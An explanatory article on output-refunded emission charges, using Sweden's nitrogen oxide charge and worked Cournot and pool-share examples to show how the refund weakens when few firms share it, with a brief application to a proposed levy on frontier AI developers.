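# Refunding emission charges in proportion to output when few firms share the refund

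## What an output-refunded emission charge is

An output-refunded emission charge is a charge on each unit of pollution a firm emits, with the revenue returned to the paying firms in proportion to how much each produces. Economists usually call this arrangement output-based refunding. The state keeps only the cost of running the scheme. A firm that pollutes more per unit of product than the group's average loses money, a cleaner one gains, and an average one breaks even. Since 1992, Sweden has had such a charge on nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns and which acidify lakes and pollute the air.

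### Charging for harm to others

The owner of a power station pays for fuel, staff and boilers, but not for the damage its smoke does to people downwind, and so has no financial reason to limit it. Economists call this kind of uncompensated harm an externality. The standard remedy, which goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou, is to put a price on it. In Carolyn Fischer's *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues* (2001), the right price for a unit of emissions is the damage that one more unit would do. A firm that pays this price will cut emissions as long as doing so costs less than the harm they would cause.

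The emission charge, *t*, is the payment per unit of pollution. Output, *q*, is the quantity a firm produces, and emission intensity, *m*, is its emissions per unit of output. The firm therefore emits *m* × *q* and pays *t* × *m* × *q*. It can reduce this bill by producing less. It can also lower *m*, which economists call abatement, by tuning its equipment, changing its fuel or fitting a filter.

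A firm that pays an emission charge will cut emissions as long as removing another kilogram costs less than the charge. Suppose that a heating plant can remove a first tonne of nitrogen oxides by adjusting the air supply, at 5 kronor per kilogram, a second by rebuilding its burners, at 30 kronor, and a third with a catalyst, at 70 kronor. If the charge is 40 kronor per kilogram, the plant will adjust the air and rebuild the burners but will not buy the catalyst. With finer steps between the options, it would stop exactly where the last kilogram removed cost 40 kronor. The cost of that last unit is the marginal abatement cost, and it normally rises as a firm gets cleaner, because the cheap measures come first. *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that the Swedish plants seem to have followed this order, using up the free or nearly free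 adjustments to combustion before they moved on to expensive equipment.

A uniform charge also minimizes the total cost of a given amount of abatement, which matters a good deal once firms differ in size. If every firm abates until its last unit costs *t*, the last unit costs the same everywhere, and reallocating abatement among firms can't lower the total cost. If instead one plant spent 60 kronor on its last kilogram and another spent 20, moving one kilogram of abatement from the first plant to the second would save 40 kronor and leave the air just as clean. The regulator doesn't need to know any firm's costs to get the cheapest allocation.

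### The refund rule

All of this holds whatever happens to the revenue. Under output-based refunding, the revenue goes back to the firms that paid it. Those firms form the refund pool. Write *Q* for the pool's total output and *M* for its average emission intensity, which is total emissions divided by total output. *M* is an output-weighted average, so a large producer counts for more in it than a small one. Total revenue is then *t* × *M* × *Q*. Each firm receives a fraction of this equal to its pool share, *s* = *q*/*Q*, which comes to *t* × *M* × *q*. Subtract the refund from the bill and the firm's net payment is

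*t* × *m* × *q* − *t* × *M* × *q* = *t*(*m* − *M*)*q*.

Whether a firm gains or loses on net depends only on whether it emits less or more per unit of output than the pool average. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, express the same condition in terms of shares, with a firm gaining when its share of the pool's output is larger than its share of the pool's emissions.

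Take a pool of two firms and a charge of 10 per unit of emissions.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (*q*) | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Emission intensity (*m*) | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Emissions | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Charge paid | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Pool share (*s*) | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Refund | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Net payment | 1,500 | −1,500 | 0 |

Both firms emit the same amount and pay the same charge, but B makes three times as much product, so A in effect pays B 1,500. Net payments sum to zero in a pool of any size because the refunds add up to exactly what the firms paid in.

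Section 15 of *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990), in the Swedish Code of Statutes, contains the same rule. It divides the proceeds according to each applicant's share of the "useful energy" that all applicants produced. The Act now sets the charge at 50 kronor per kilogram, and the average intensity in 2024 was 0.176 kilograms per megawatt-hour, so the formula gives a refund of 50 × 0.176, or 8.80 kronor per megawatt-hour. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency (Naturvårdsverket) reports in *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) that it paid out 8.61. Its administrative costs account for nearly all of the difference.

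A refund of this kind needs a measure of output that makes sense for every firm in the pool. Sweden's pool includes power stations, paper mills, sawmills and food factories, which make very different products but all run large boilers. The useful energy from those boilers served as a reasonably neutral measure of output. Without a common unit, a regulator cannot calculate each firm's share of the pool.

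### Other uses of the money

The two firms in the table show how this charge differs from three close alternatives. If the government kept the revenue, as it does with an ordinary tax, A and B would each be 3,000 poorer. If it returned the money in proportion to past emissions, the usual basis for handing out free tradable permits, two firms with equal past emissions would each get 3,000 back, whatever they did now. With a fixed rebate, the regulator would announce a payment of 15 per unit of output in advance and not change it later.

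The fixed rebate and the refunded charge both come to 15 per unit of output in the table (10 × 1.5), but they differ once a firm changes its behavior. If A cuts its intensity from 3 to 2, the pool's average falls to 1.25 and the refund falls to 12.50 per unit of output, for both A and B. A fixed rebate would stay at 15. Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, uses the fixed rebate as her benchmark for this reason and points out that a very similar policy has existed in practice. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline in the 1980s, the government set a fixed average lead content per gallon, which corresponded to *M* except that no refinery could change it. Refineries that stayed below this standard could sell credits to those above it.

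### Why governments refund

Judged only on efficiency, refunding an emission charge looks worse than not refunding it. The firms in the pool pay to abate, but as a group they pay nothing for the pollution that remains. Their products are therefore cheaper than they would be if the price included the harm from that pollution, and people buy more of them. Each extra unit of output also earns its producer more of the refund, so the refund subsidizes production. Governments have accepted these drawbacks mainly for reasons of politics and measurement.

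A plain charge is politically difficult because it makes firms pay twice. The heating plant described above would pay for its new burners and then pay 40 kronor for every kilogram it still emitted. Sterner and Höglund note that the burden is heaviest in the first years, when firms invest in abatement and also face their largest tax bills, and that polluters can threaten to move or close. A refund removes the second cost for the industry as a whole. It also divides the opposition, since the cleaner firms stand to profit. Fredriksson and Sterner (2005) argue in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment* that such firms may even lobby for a higher charge.

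It is harder to establish how much the refund contributed to Sweden's high charge, because nobody can observe what the Swedish parliament would have done without it. Sterner and Höglund judged that a tax of the same size would not have been feasible. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner point to France, which introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 at a rate that was still below 1% of Sweden's a decade later. The comparison is only suggestive, because France earmarked the revenue for investment subsidies, so its charge was not a plain tax either.

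Swedish industry's behavior is perhaps better evidence. The forestry and energy trade associations, Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen (2023), wrote a letter opposing a plan to turn the charge into an ordinary tax. They wrote that the refund had helped make such a high charge possible, and that it rewarded energy efficiency because a plant earns its refund on the energy it delivers, not the fuel it burns. The associations had an obvious interest in keeping the money, but the political argument for refunding predicts that interest. Naturvårdsverket, the environmental agency, had earlier judged in *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift* that support for a direct switch to a tax was low. It proposed cutting the refund from 100% to 60% of the revenue instead.

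A boiler's nitrogen oxide emissions depend on temperature and oxygen as well as fuel, so inspectors cannot calculate them from fuel purchases. They need instruments that measure emissions continuously. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report an estimate that these cost between 140,000 and 193,000 kronor per plant each year in the 1990s. This was too expensive for small plants, so when the Swedish charge began, at 40 kronor per kilogram, it covered only about 200 large plants, each producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year.

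A plain tax on those plants alone would have given every small boiler an advantage, including the inefficient ones, and encouraged companies to build more of them. This is an example of leakage, in which production and the harm it causes shift to firms that the charge does not cover. Production can also shift to foreign competitors. A refund reduces leakage because the covered plants, as a group, no longer bear the charge itself, but it does not eliminate leakage because they still bear the cost of abatement and monitoring.

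Sterner and Höglund called Sweden's scheme the clearest example they could find of an output-refunded charge. Other countries, including Colombia and China, returned part of their charge revenue to polluters, but typically as money for abatement projects.

### When the firms are few

The firms considered so far have been too small to affect prices, but many polluting industries have firms with market power, which means they can raise the price of their product by producing less. Such industries tend to produce too little even without regulation. The usual model for this is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' quantities as given. Suppose two firms can make a product for 10 a unit, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. With many competing sellers, output would rise to 90 and the price would fall to 10. In the Cournot model,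 each of the two firms stops at 30 because one more unit would lower the price on all the units it already sells, so buyers get 60 units at a price of 40. An emission charge raises the firms' costs and reduces output further, so a refund that subsidizes production might help. Fischer considers the model a reasonable fit for electricity generators, which sell an identical good and decide how much capacity to build, but a poorer fit for products such as cars, which differ between makers.

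A firm can have a large share of the refund pool without having any influence on the price of its product. Fischer's example is an industry that sells on a world market but pays a charge at home, where a single firm may account for half of the local pool. In the formula *t*(*m* − *M*)*q*, a firm that makes up a large part of the pool also makes up a large part of *M*, so when it cleans up, it lowers the average that determines its own refund. If the pool has only one firm, *m* equals *M*, so the firm's net payment is zero however much it pollutes, and the charge gives it no reason to abate. Sweden has stayed far from this case, and by 2009 no single owner had ever produced more than 12% of the pool's output in a year.

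A levy on the risks of artificial intelligence would have few firms sharing the refund, because very few companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The levy would charge each of these frontier AI developers in proportion to the expected harm that its systems impose on others. If a government refunded the proceeds according to output, it would subsidize the scale of the activity it considered dangerous, and each company's share would be large enough to shift the average against which its payment was measured. Whether the levy could still make developers more careful depends on how strong these two effects are and whether a different refund rule could weaken them.

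## How the refund subsidizes output when firms are many

The subsidy to output is easiest to see in a pool of many small firms. If a firm with a thousandth of the pool's output cuts its emission intensity by 1, the pool's average, *M*, falls by only 0.001. The firm can therefore treat the refund per unit of output, *t* × *M*, as fixed, so the refund does not weaken its charge as it would a large firm's. The firm also has no influence on the price of its product.

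### A small firm's two decisions

Suppose that a unit of output costs *k* to make, and that lowering its emission intensity by *x* adds *a*(*x*) to the cost. If the product sells at a price *P*, the firm's profit on each unit is

*P* − *k* − *a*(*x*) − *t* × *m* + *t* × *M*.

The firm chooses how clean to be and how much to produce. Removing one more unit of emissions saves it *t* and leaves its refund unchanged, because *M* does not change. The firm therefore abates until removing the last unit costs *t*, as it would under a plain charge.

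The refund does change how much the firm produces. Each extra unit of output brings in another *t* × *M*, and firms keep expanding for as long as another unit makes a profit. In a competitive market, this drives the price down until it just covers the cost:

*P* = *k* + *a*(*x*) + *t*(*m* − *M*).

Under a plain charge, the last term would be *t* × *m*. With the refund, if all firms are alike, *m* equals *M* and the last term is zero, so the price rises only by the cost of abatement. Fischer derives this result for identical firms with constant unit costs. Sterner and Höglund use a more general cost function and find the same subsidy. When pool shares are small, the refund reduces the price at which firms will supply a given quantity, and the reduction equals *t* × *M*.

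Firms that are cleaner than average receive more in refunds for an extra unit of output than they pay in emission charges on it, and they may produce more than they would with no policy at all. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020) point out in *Refunding Emission Payments* that this could happen to every firm in a pool at once. A blast furnace, for example, needs a lot of energy to stay hot however much metal it smelts, so an extra tonne of metal adds little to the owner's emission bill but earns the full average refund.

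### A worked example

Suppose buyers want 200 − *P* units of a product at price *P*. Each unit costs 100 to make and causes 10 units of emissions. Lowering emissions per unit by *x* adds *x*²/2 to the cost of each unit, so the last unit of emissions removed costs *x*.

With no policy, the price is 100, output is 100 and emissions are 1,000. With a charge of 4 per unit of emissions, firms cut emissions per unit of output from 10 to 6, at a cost of 8 per unit of output. If the government keeps the revenue, the price must also cover the charge on the remaining emissions, 4 × 6 = 24, so it rises to 132. Output falls to 68 and emissions fall to 408. If the government refunds the revenue, firms get the 24 back on each unit of output, and competition leads them to pass it on to buyers. The price is then 108, output is 92 and emissions are 552.

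Firms emit the same amount per unit of output under both charges. The plain charge cuts emissions by 592, of which 400 comes from making the original 100 units more cleanly and 192 from making 32 fewer units. The refunded charge also cuts 400 through cleaner production, but only 48 through lower output.

To reach emissions of 408 with a refund, a regulator has to set a higher charge, about 5.26. Firms then cut their emission intensity to 4.74, and output settles at about 86.

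| | No policy | Plain charge of 4 | Refunded charge of 4 | Refunded charge of 5.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission intensity | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4.74 |
| Price | 100 | 132 | 108 | 113.9 |
| Output | 100 | 68 | 92 | 86.1 |
| Emissions | 1,000 | 408 | 552 | 408 |
| Surplus lost | 0 | 1,056 | 768 | 1,289 |

Surplus here means what the product is worth to buyers beyond what they pay for it, plus any revenue the government keeps. Firms add nothing because competition leaves them no profit in this example. The last row leaves out the benefit of lower emissions, which is the same in the two columns where emissions are 408.

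### The cost of keeping output up

Cutting emissions to 408 costs 1,056 with a plain charge and about 1,289 with a refunded one. Under the plain charge, firms spend 544 on abatement, and the other 512 is the value of the 32 units of output no longer made. Under the refunded charge, abatement costs about 1,193 and the lost output only 96. Firms pay up to 5.26 to remove a unit of emissions, even though cutting output slightly would be much cheaper. The last unit of output costs 113.9 to make and is worth 113.9 to its buyer, so giving it up would cost society nothing and avoid 4.74 units of emissions, but the refund removes firms' reason to do so.

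Fischer concludes that, for any given cut in emissions, refunding by output leads to too much production and too much spending on abatement. Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, also find refunding harmful under perfect competition. Neither result necessarily holds in markets with other distortions. These include market power and three distortions that Fischer and Fox (2010), in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy*, identify as important for climate policy: taxes on labor, leakage abroad and leakage to uncovered firms at home.

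How much harm the refund does in practice depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices. If they bought the same quantity at any price, a plain charge would not reduce output either, and the refund would do no harm. Buyers in the example are quite responsive, since a 32% price increase cuts output by 32%. Sterner and Höglund estimated a far smaller effect for Sweden. A nitrogen oxide tax at the level of the Swedish charge would have been about $1.50 per megawatt-hour, less than 10% of the cost of producing energy. Assuming that a 10% price increase cuts electricity use by 3% in the short run, they estimated that the tax would have cut output by 2–3%. They warned that the effect could be very important for greenhouse gases.

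The short-run figure probably understates the long-run loss. Given time, buyers can insulate their houses or switch to other products, and Fischer argues that the distortion grows as these options become available. Low prices also discourage companies from developing such alternatives, because fewer people want an energy-saving device when energy is cheap.

In Sweden's refund pool, average emission intensity fell by 56% between 1992 and 2013, from 0.41 to 0.18 kilograms per megawatt-hour, while total emissions fell by only 14% (Heimvik 2020, *Refunded emission payments scheme*). These figures imply that output roughly doubled, but they do not measure the subsidy's effect, because output might have grown without it. Some of the growth also came from about 170 smaller plants that Sweden brought into the scheme in 1996 and 1997.

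The size of the subsidy also depends on who belongs to the pool. In the example, if producers with no emissions joined until they made up half the pool's output, and their product did not compete with the original one, the average intensity would fall from 6 to 3, the refund would fall from 24 to 12, and the price of the original product would rise from 108 to 120. Fischer shows that as such newcomers come to dominate the pool, the original firms end up paying the charge without a refund, while the newcomers receive the money. Sweden prevents this by keeping zero-emission producers, such as nuclear power stations, out of the scheme.

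### When the alternative is a low charge

All these comparisons assume that the government could impose a plain charge at the right level. Hagem and colleagues reply that governments tend to use refunds where they can't do so, and that it may therefore be fairer to compare a high refunded charge with a low plain charge, which would reduce emissions less.

The refunded charge has to be higher than the plain charge. In the example, suppose each unit of emissions does 4 worth of damage. A plain charge of 4 is then ideal. It avoids 2,368 in damage and loses 1,056 in surplus, so society gains 1,312. With a refunded charge of 4, society gains 1,024.

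The government can do slightly better by raising the refunded charge above the damage, which partly makes up for the missing reduction in output. Fischer finds that the best charge equals the damage multiplied by one plus the percentage by which output would rise if intensity rose by 1%. In the example, this charge is 4 × 1.288, or about 5.15, and the gain is 1,079. This rule comes from a model of a single industry, and Fischer notes that in models of the whole economy the best refunded charge can also be lower than the ideal plain charge.

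A plain charge of 1 would gain 652, one of 2 would gain 1,050, and one of 3 would gain 1,254. The two policies produce the same gain when the plain charge is about 2.1. Offering the industry a refund would therefore be a mistake if the legislature would accept a plain charge of 3, but well worthwhile if it would accept only 1. This break-even point would differ in another industry, and it would be lower if the government could use the revenue from a plain charge to cut taxes that discourage work, which it can't do with money it refunds.

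### Whether cleaner firms lobby for a higher charge

The case for refunding therefore rests on the political claim that the industry will tolerate a much higher charge if the money is refunded. Fredriksson and Sterner (2004) model this claim formally in *The Political Economy of Refunded Emissions Payment Programs*, an earlier version of their 2005 article. In the model, a small country has a polluting industry with a clean and a dirty group of firms. Each group forms a lobby and offers the government an amount of money that depends on the charge the government sets. The government cares about both this money and general welfare. Consumers suffer from the pollution but do not form a lobby.

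The clean group can gain from a higher charge. Suppose firms A and B in the previous section's table now stand for groups of small firms. Group B has an intensity of 1 and makes 75% of the output, while group A has an intensity of 3. If the government raises the charge from 10 to 11 and nobody changes their behavior, revenue rises by 600. Group B pays 300 of this and receives 450, so it gains 150 at A's expense. In reality, both groups would emit less and revenue would rise by less than 600, but B would still gain if revenue rose by more than 400.

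Both groups in the model lobby for a lower rate under a plain charge, but the clean group may lobby for a higher one when the revenue is refunded. The industry as a whole still pushes the charge down, though less hard than it would without the refund. The effect also depends on whether firms trust that they will get the money. Officials may divert some of the revenue, and in the model the charge rises with the share that reaches firms. By the same logic, the Swedish environmental agency's proposal to refund only 60% would have increased resistance to a high charge.

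Several of the model's assumptions matter for how far to trust it:

- **The world market fixes the product's price.** Firms cannot pass the charge on, so they have a strong reason to fight it. This suits paper better than district heating, which companies sell locally. In the worked example above, by contrast, buyers bear the whole cost and firms earn no profit under any policy, so firms would have no reason to lobby at all.
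- **Cleaner firms are larger.** They pay less per unit, keep more of the price and therefore produce more. This gives the clean lobby a larger part of the refund, but an industry's biggest plant may well be an old and dirty one.
- **Clean and dirty firms lobby separately.** Swedish companies lobby through trade associations, which they organize by industry. Sterner and Höglund found both net payers and net recipients in every industry, so an association has to represent both.
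- **The refund already exists.** The model compares the lobbying with and without a refund, but does not explain why a government would adopt one.

The last assumption leaves out that industry may care how the revenue is used. Aidt (2010), in *Green taxes*, models lobbying over both the tax rate and the use of the revenue, and finds that polluters may prefer the money to go to voters. A government that has pleased its voters will ask less of polluters in return for a lower tax. An industry that could influence both decisions might therefore give up its refund to get a lower charge.

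Sweden's experience supports the model's prediction of weaker resistance better than its prediction that clean firms will campaign for a higher charge. In the 1990s, the energy sector received about 30 million kronor a year more than it paid, and the pulp and paper industry paid about 30 million more than it received. According to Sterner and Höglund, only paper firms complained, and they asked for a separate pool for each industry so that they would no longer have to compete with cleaner power stations for the refund. Fischer predicts this kind of dispute, in which dirty producers want regulators to define product groups narrowly and clean producers want them defined broadly.

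Hagem and colleagues add that Sweden later raised the charge and extended it to more firms with little opposition from industry. In 2023, the forestry and energy associations defended the refund together, although the model implies that net payers and net recipients would take opposite sides. None of this is evidence that a clean firm ever asked for a higher rate.

### Refunding by abatement spending

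Norway has returned the money by helping firms pay for cleaner equipment. It introduced a plain tax on nitrogen oxides in 2007, at 15 kroner per kilogram. Business organizations objected and proposed a fund, which began in 2008. Firms that join are exempt from the tax and instead pay the fund a lower fee, which was 4 kroner for ships. Sweden's method would have been hard to apply in Norway because ships and offshore platforms had no continuous measurement of emissions and no common unit of output.

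Hagem and colleagues compare such a refund of abatement spending with a refund by output, again for firms too small to affect the averages. To reach a given emission target, the refund by spending needs a lower charge than a plain tax does, because buying equipment reduces a firm's bill and the fund pays part of the price. The refund by output needs a higher charge than a plain tax. Both refunds lead firms to rely too much on equipment and too little on reducing output.

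In the worked example, a fee of about 1.88 would bring emissions down to 408 if the fund paid 64% of the cost of abatement. Firms would cut their intensity to 4.74 and sell 86.1 units at 113.9, as they would with an output refund and a charge of 5.26. The results match because, in the example, doubling both output and abatement equipment exactly doubles emissions. Hagem and colleagues think emissions are more likely to less than double. If doubling output alone doubles a plant's emissions, doubling its equipment too should keep them below that. When emissions less than double, refunding by abatement spending leads to lower output than refunding by output, and it reaches the target at a lower total cost.

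Cleaner firms tend to prefer a refund based on output, which can leave them better off than they would be with no policy. Dirtier firms tend to prefer a refund based on spending, because the charge is lower and they have more equipment to buy. In Norway, shipowners whose vessels were already due for a refit benefited most.

Basing the refund on abatement spending also requires the regulator to know what abatement costs, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate those costs. Some projects, such as rebuilding an engine to use less fuel, would pay for themselves even without a subsidy. A firm might also choose equipment whose cost is hard to check over equipment that removes more pollution for the money.

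### Refunding by emission cuts

A government could instead pay firms for each unit of emissions they cut. Amundsen and Heimvik (2024), in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, compare this with refunding by output and recommend paying for cuts where a government cannot use a single tax or a quota system. Unlike a refund by output, a refund for emission cuts can achieve the same result as the best plain tax.

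In Heimvik's working paper, a firm that emits one unit less saves the charge and also earns the refund, so its incentive to abate is the sum of the two. In the worked example, the government would set a charge of 2.37 and pay 1.63 for each unit of emissions below the original 1,000. Emissions fall to 408 units, so the charge raises about 966, just enough to pay for the 592 units removed. The combined incentive of 4 applies whether firms cut emissions by abating or by producing less. The price therefore rises to 132 and output falls to 68, as under the plain charge, but the industry gets the revenue back.

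The scheme is in effect a plain charge of 4 whose revenue goes back to firms in proportion to their past emissions. It requires a baseline for each firm, which is the amount it would have emitted without the policy. Heimvik treats these baselines as known and constant, but a real regulator would have to estimate them and decide what to give a new firm with no past emissions. Firms with high emissions per unit of output gain from this refund because their baselines are high, whereas an output refund benefits clean firms.

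Whether a refund for emission cuts is a better compromise than a refund by output depends on why the plain charge was unacceptable. If firms objected to money leaving the industry, this refund meets their objection without any loss of efficiency. If the government was worried about closures and lost jobs, the refund does not help, because output falls as far as it would under the plain charge.

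## How the charge weakens when firms are few

Unlike the small firms considered so far, a firm that receives a large share of the refunds noticeably lowers its own refund when it cuts its emissions, so it loses part of what it saves on the charge.

### What a firm saves by cleaning up

Firms A and B from the earlier example make 25% and 75% of their pool's output, emit 300 units each and pay a charge of 10 per unit. If A removes 100 units of emissions without changing its output, its bill falls by 1,000. The money available for refunds also falls by 1,000, and A receives a quarter of that money, so its refund falls by 250 and it saves 750 overall. If B removes 100 units instead, its bill also falls by 1,000, but its refund falls by 750, so it saves only 250. The same cleanup is worth three times as much to A as to B, although both pay the same official charge.

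Fischer derives the general rule. If a firm raises its emission intensity by one unit, it pays *t* more on each unit of output. The pool's average rises by the firm's pool share, *s*, so the firm's refund rises by *t* × *s* on each unit of output. What it loses per extra unit of emissions is therefore

*t* − *t* × *s* = *t*(1 − *s*).

The effective charge, *t*(1 − *s*), is 7.50 for A and 2.50 for B. A firm abates until the last unit removed costs it this amount rather than the full *t*. With a single firm in the pool, *s* is 1 and the effective charge is zero. The same would be true if the pool had several firms that agreed to act as one.

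Since net payments sum to zero, any amount one firm saves by cutting emissions comes from the others. When A removes 100 units, it saves 750 and B's refund falls by the same amount.

Sterner and Höglund had found the same factor, 1 − *s*, in 2000, but they were writing about Sweden and gave it little weight. They argued that when shares are small, the factor matters less than the uncertainty about abatement costs and pollution damage. That is reasonable for a firm with 1% of the pool, which faces 99% of the charge, and even the largest owner in Sweden's pool, with 12%, faced 88%. But each firm faces 80% of the charge in a pool of five equal firms, and only half in a pool of two.

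How much the charge weakens depends on the share of the refund pool that a single decision-maker controls, not on market power itself. A company may be the only seller of heat in its town and still make up a tiny part of a national refund pool, in which case it faces nearly the full charge. A company with ten plants controls the combined share of all ten.

### The charge on extra output

A large pool share also changes what a firm pays or earns when it expands. An extra unit of output adds *m* units of emissions, each of which costs the firm the effective charge, *t*(1 − *s*). The extra unit also earns the average refund, *t* × *M*. But it increases the pool's total output, so the same money has to stretch over more units, and the firm loses a little of the refund on everything it already makes. This takes away a fraction *s* of the gain. The net charge on an extra unit is

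*t* × *m* × (1 − *s*) − *t* × *M* × (1 − *s*) = *t*(*m* − *M*)(1 − *s*).

With a fixed rebate, the net charge on an extra unit of output would be *t*(*m* − *M*), so firm A would pay 15 and firm B would gain 5. When the refund depends on the two firms' own output and emissions, A pays only 11.25 and B gains only 1.25.

So when few firms share the refund, a dirty firm loses less by expanding and a clean firm gains less. A charge can reduce pollution by moving production from dirty firms to clean ones, as well as by making each firm cleaner, and both effects are weaker when the refund is shared among few firms.

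### A pool of three firms

Fischer's formula gives the effective charge for an individual firm. The average for a whole pool follows from it in one further step, which is not in her paper. Weight each firm's effective charge by its share of output, and remember that the shares add up to 1:

sum of *s* × *t*(1 − *s*) = *t*(1 − sum of *s*²) = *t*(1 − *H*).

*H* is the concentration index, the sum of the squared pool shares. Competition authorities calculate the same sum from shares of a product market when they review mergers. In a pool of equal firms, *H* is one divided by the number of firms, so ten firms have an *H* of 0.1 and face 90% of the charge on average.

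In this example, three firms produce 50%, 30% and 20% of a pool's output, and their shares stay fixed. The charge is 4 per unit of emissions. Each firm has a starting intensity of 10 and an abatement cost of *x*²/2, like the small firms in the previous section. Those small firms cut their intensity by 4 at this charge, while these three cut theirs by 2, 2.8 and 3.2.

| | Large firm | Middle firm | Small firm | Pool average |
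|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool share | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| **Charge of 4** | | | | |
| Effective charge | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.48 |
| Cut in intensity | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.48 |
| Abatement cost per unit of output | 2 | 3.92 | 5.12 | 3.20 |
| **Charge of 6.45** | | | | |
| Cut in intensity | 3.23 | 4.52 | 5.16 | 4 |
| Abatement cost per unit of output | 5.20 | 10.20 | 13.32 | 8.32 |

The concentration index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the average effective charge is 62% of 4, or 2.48. The average cut is also 2.48 because the marginal abatement cost rises in a straight line and is the same for all three firms. With other cost curves, *t*(1 − *H*) would still be the average effective charge, but the average cut would not follow it exactly.

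The largest firm has the highest emission intensity, 8 against a pool average of 7.52, and pays the other two a net 1.92 per unit of output. All three firms have the same options for cutting emissions, but the largest uses fewer of them because it would get back half of any extra charge it paid. An outsider who saw only the payments might wrongly conclude that it had worse equipment or engineers.

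Mergers weaken the charge further. If the middle and small firms merged, the pool would consist of two equal firms, and each would cut its intensity by 2. The average cut would fall from 2.48 to 2, even though the official charge and the available equipment stayed the same.

The simplest correction is to raise the charge for everyone. A charge of 4/0.62, or about 6.45, brings the average cut back to 4. A regulator can calculate this without new data from firms, since it already needs their shares to divide the refund. But the cuts remain unequal. The small firm pays 5.16 to remove its last unit of emissions, while the large firm could have removed another for 3.23. Abatement costs 8.32 per unit of output on average, about 4% more than the 8 it would cost if each firm cut its intensity by 4.

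Repairing the incentive raises abatement costs by only 4% here, but the increase depends on how uneven the firms' shares are. Equal firms would all respond equally to the higher charge, so there would be no extra cost. In a pool of two firms with shares of 80% and 20%, the regulator would have to raise the charge from 4 to 12.50 to get an average cut in intensity of 4. The large firm would cut its intensity by 2.5 and the small one by 10, which would eliminate the small firm's emissions. Total abatement costs would be 56% higher than with equal cuts. A uniform charge works poorly when shares are this uneven, and the regulator would do better to vary the charge or the refund from firm to firm.

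### When the same firms share a market

The three firms had fixed shares of output. In reality, the charge and the refund affect how much each firm produces, and in a concentrated industry each firm's output also affects the price. Fischer studies this with a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms each choose both their output and their emission intensity. She compares the refund with a fixed rebate that pays out exactly what the charge brings in.

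Suppose first that the two firms are identical. As in the earlier Cournot example, a unit costs 10 to make and sells for 100 minus the total quantity. Each unit causes 10 units of emissions, and abatement again costs *x*²/2. Without a policy, the firms sell 60 units and emit 600. With a charge of 4 and a fixed rebate, they cut emissions per unit by 4, sell 54.7 units and emit 328. With the same charge and an output-based refund, each faces an effective charge of 2 and cuts emissions per unit by only 2. They spend less on abatement, so they sell more, 58.7 units, and emit 469. The charge reduces emissions by less than half as much with the output-based refund as with the fixed rebate.

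Fischer proves as a general result in her model that, at the same charge, output and emissions are both higher when the refund depends on what the firms do than when it is fixed. For two identical firms, doubling the charge solves the problem exactly. At a charge of 8, each faces an effective charge of 4, and this reduction is the only difference from a fixed rebate because neither firm is dirtier than the average.

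Doubling the charge is only approximately right when the firms differ. Suppose one firm still makes a unit for 10, but a unit costs the other 25. With a fixed rebate and a charge of 4, both firms cut their emission intensity by 4, and the low-cost firm sells 65% of the output. To get the same average intensity with an output-based refund, the regulator has to set a charge of about 8.7 rather than 8.

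| | Fixed rebate, charge of 4 | Output-based refund, charge of 8.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in intensity, low-cost firm | 4 | 3.12 |
| Cut in intensity, high-cost firm | 4 | 5.57 |
| Average intensity | 6 | 6 |
| Output, low-cost firm | 32.3 | 32.2 |
| Output, high-cost firm | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Price | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Emissions | 298 | 301 |
| Average cost of production and abatement | 23.2 | 24.1 |

Output is higher and the price is lower, yet each unit costs more to make. Fischer calls this paradoxical and explains that firms decide how much to produce by looking at the cost of one more unit, including charges and refunds. This cost falls for both firms. The low-cost firm spends 4.9 on abating a unit instead of 8 and pays a net charge of 2.7 on it, so the full cost of one more unit falls from 18 to 17.6. The high-cost firm spends 15.5 on abatement, but its refund exceeds its charge by 8.8 on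 each extra unit, so its full cost falls from 33 to 31.8.

The transfer from the low-cost firm to the high-cost firm raises total output. The low-cost firm's payment is spread over 32 units, while the high-cost firm receives the same total on 18, so the subsidy per unit is larger than the charge per unit. In a Cournot model with linear demand, an extra krona of unit cost reduces total output by the same amount whichever firm bears it. The subsidy therefore raises total output by more than the charge reduces it.

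These transfers don't reduce the industry's real costs. As in the pool of three, the high-cost firm cleans up too much and the low-cost firm too little, which adds about 0.7 to the average cost of a unit. Production also shifts slightly toward the high-cost firm, which adds another 0.15. Fischer's 2003 paper left open which firm would gain market share, and therefore whether total costs would always rise, because this depends on demand and abatement costs. In the version published in 2011, Fischer concludes that overall costs are also higher when firms differ and the two policies have the same intensity target.

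Adjusting the charge for the firms' size seems to matter most. If the regulator ignores their size and keeps the charge at 4, emissions are 43% higher than with a fixed rebate, even in the duopoly of identical firms. If it raises the charge to compensate, output and emissions in the duopoly of unequal firms are still off by about 1%, and unit costs by 4%. These remaining errors would be larger if the firms differed more.

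### When firms choose their equipment first

A plant can adjust the air supply to its burners from day to day, but a catalyst is a long-term investment. Once a firm installs one, its competitors know roughly how clean the firm will be and can plan their own production accordingly. Fischer therefore also considers a two-stage game in which both firms choose their emission intensities, see each other's choice and then choose their outputs.

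With a fixed rebate, the order makes no difference. Each firm wants the lowest possible cost per unit of output, including the charge, to compete for sales, and it achieves this by abating until the last unit of abatement costs *t*. With an output-based refund, a firm has an additional reason to abate, because doing so makes expansion more expensive for its rival.

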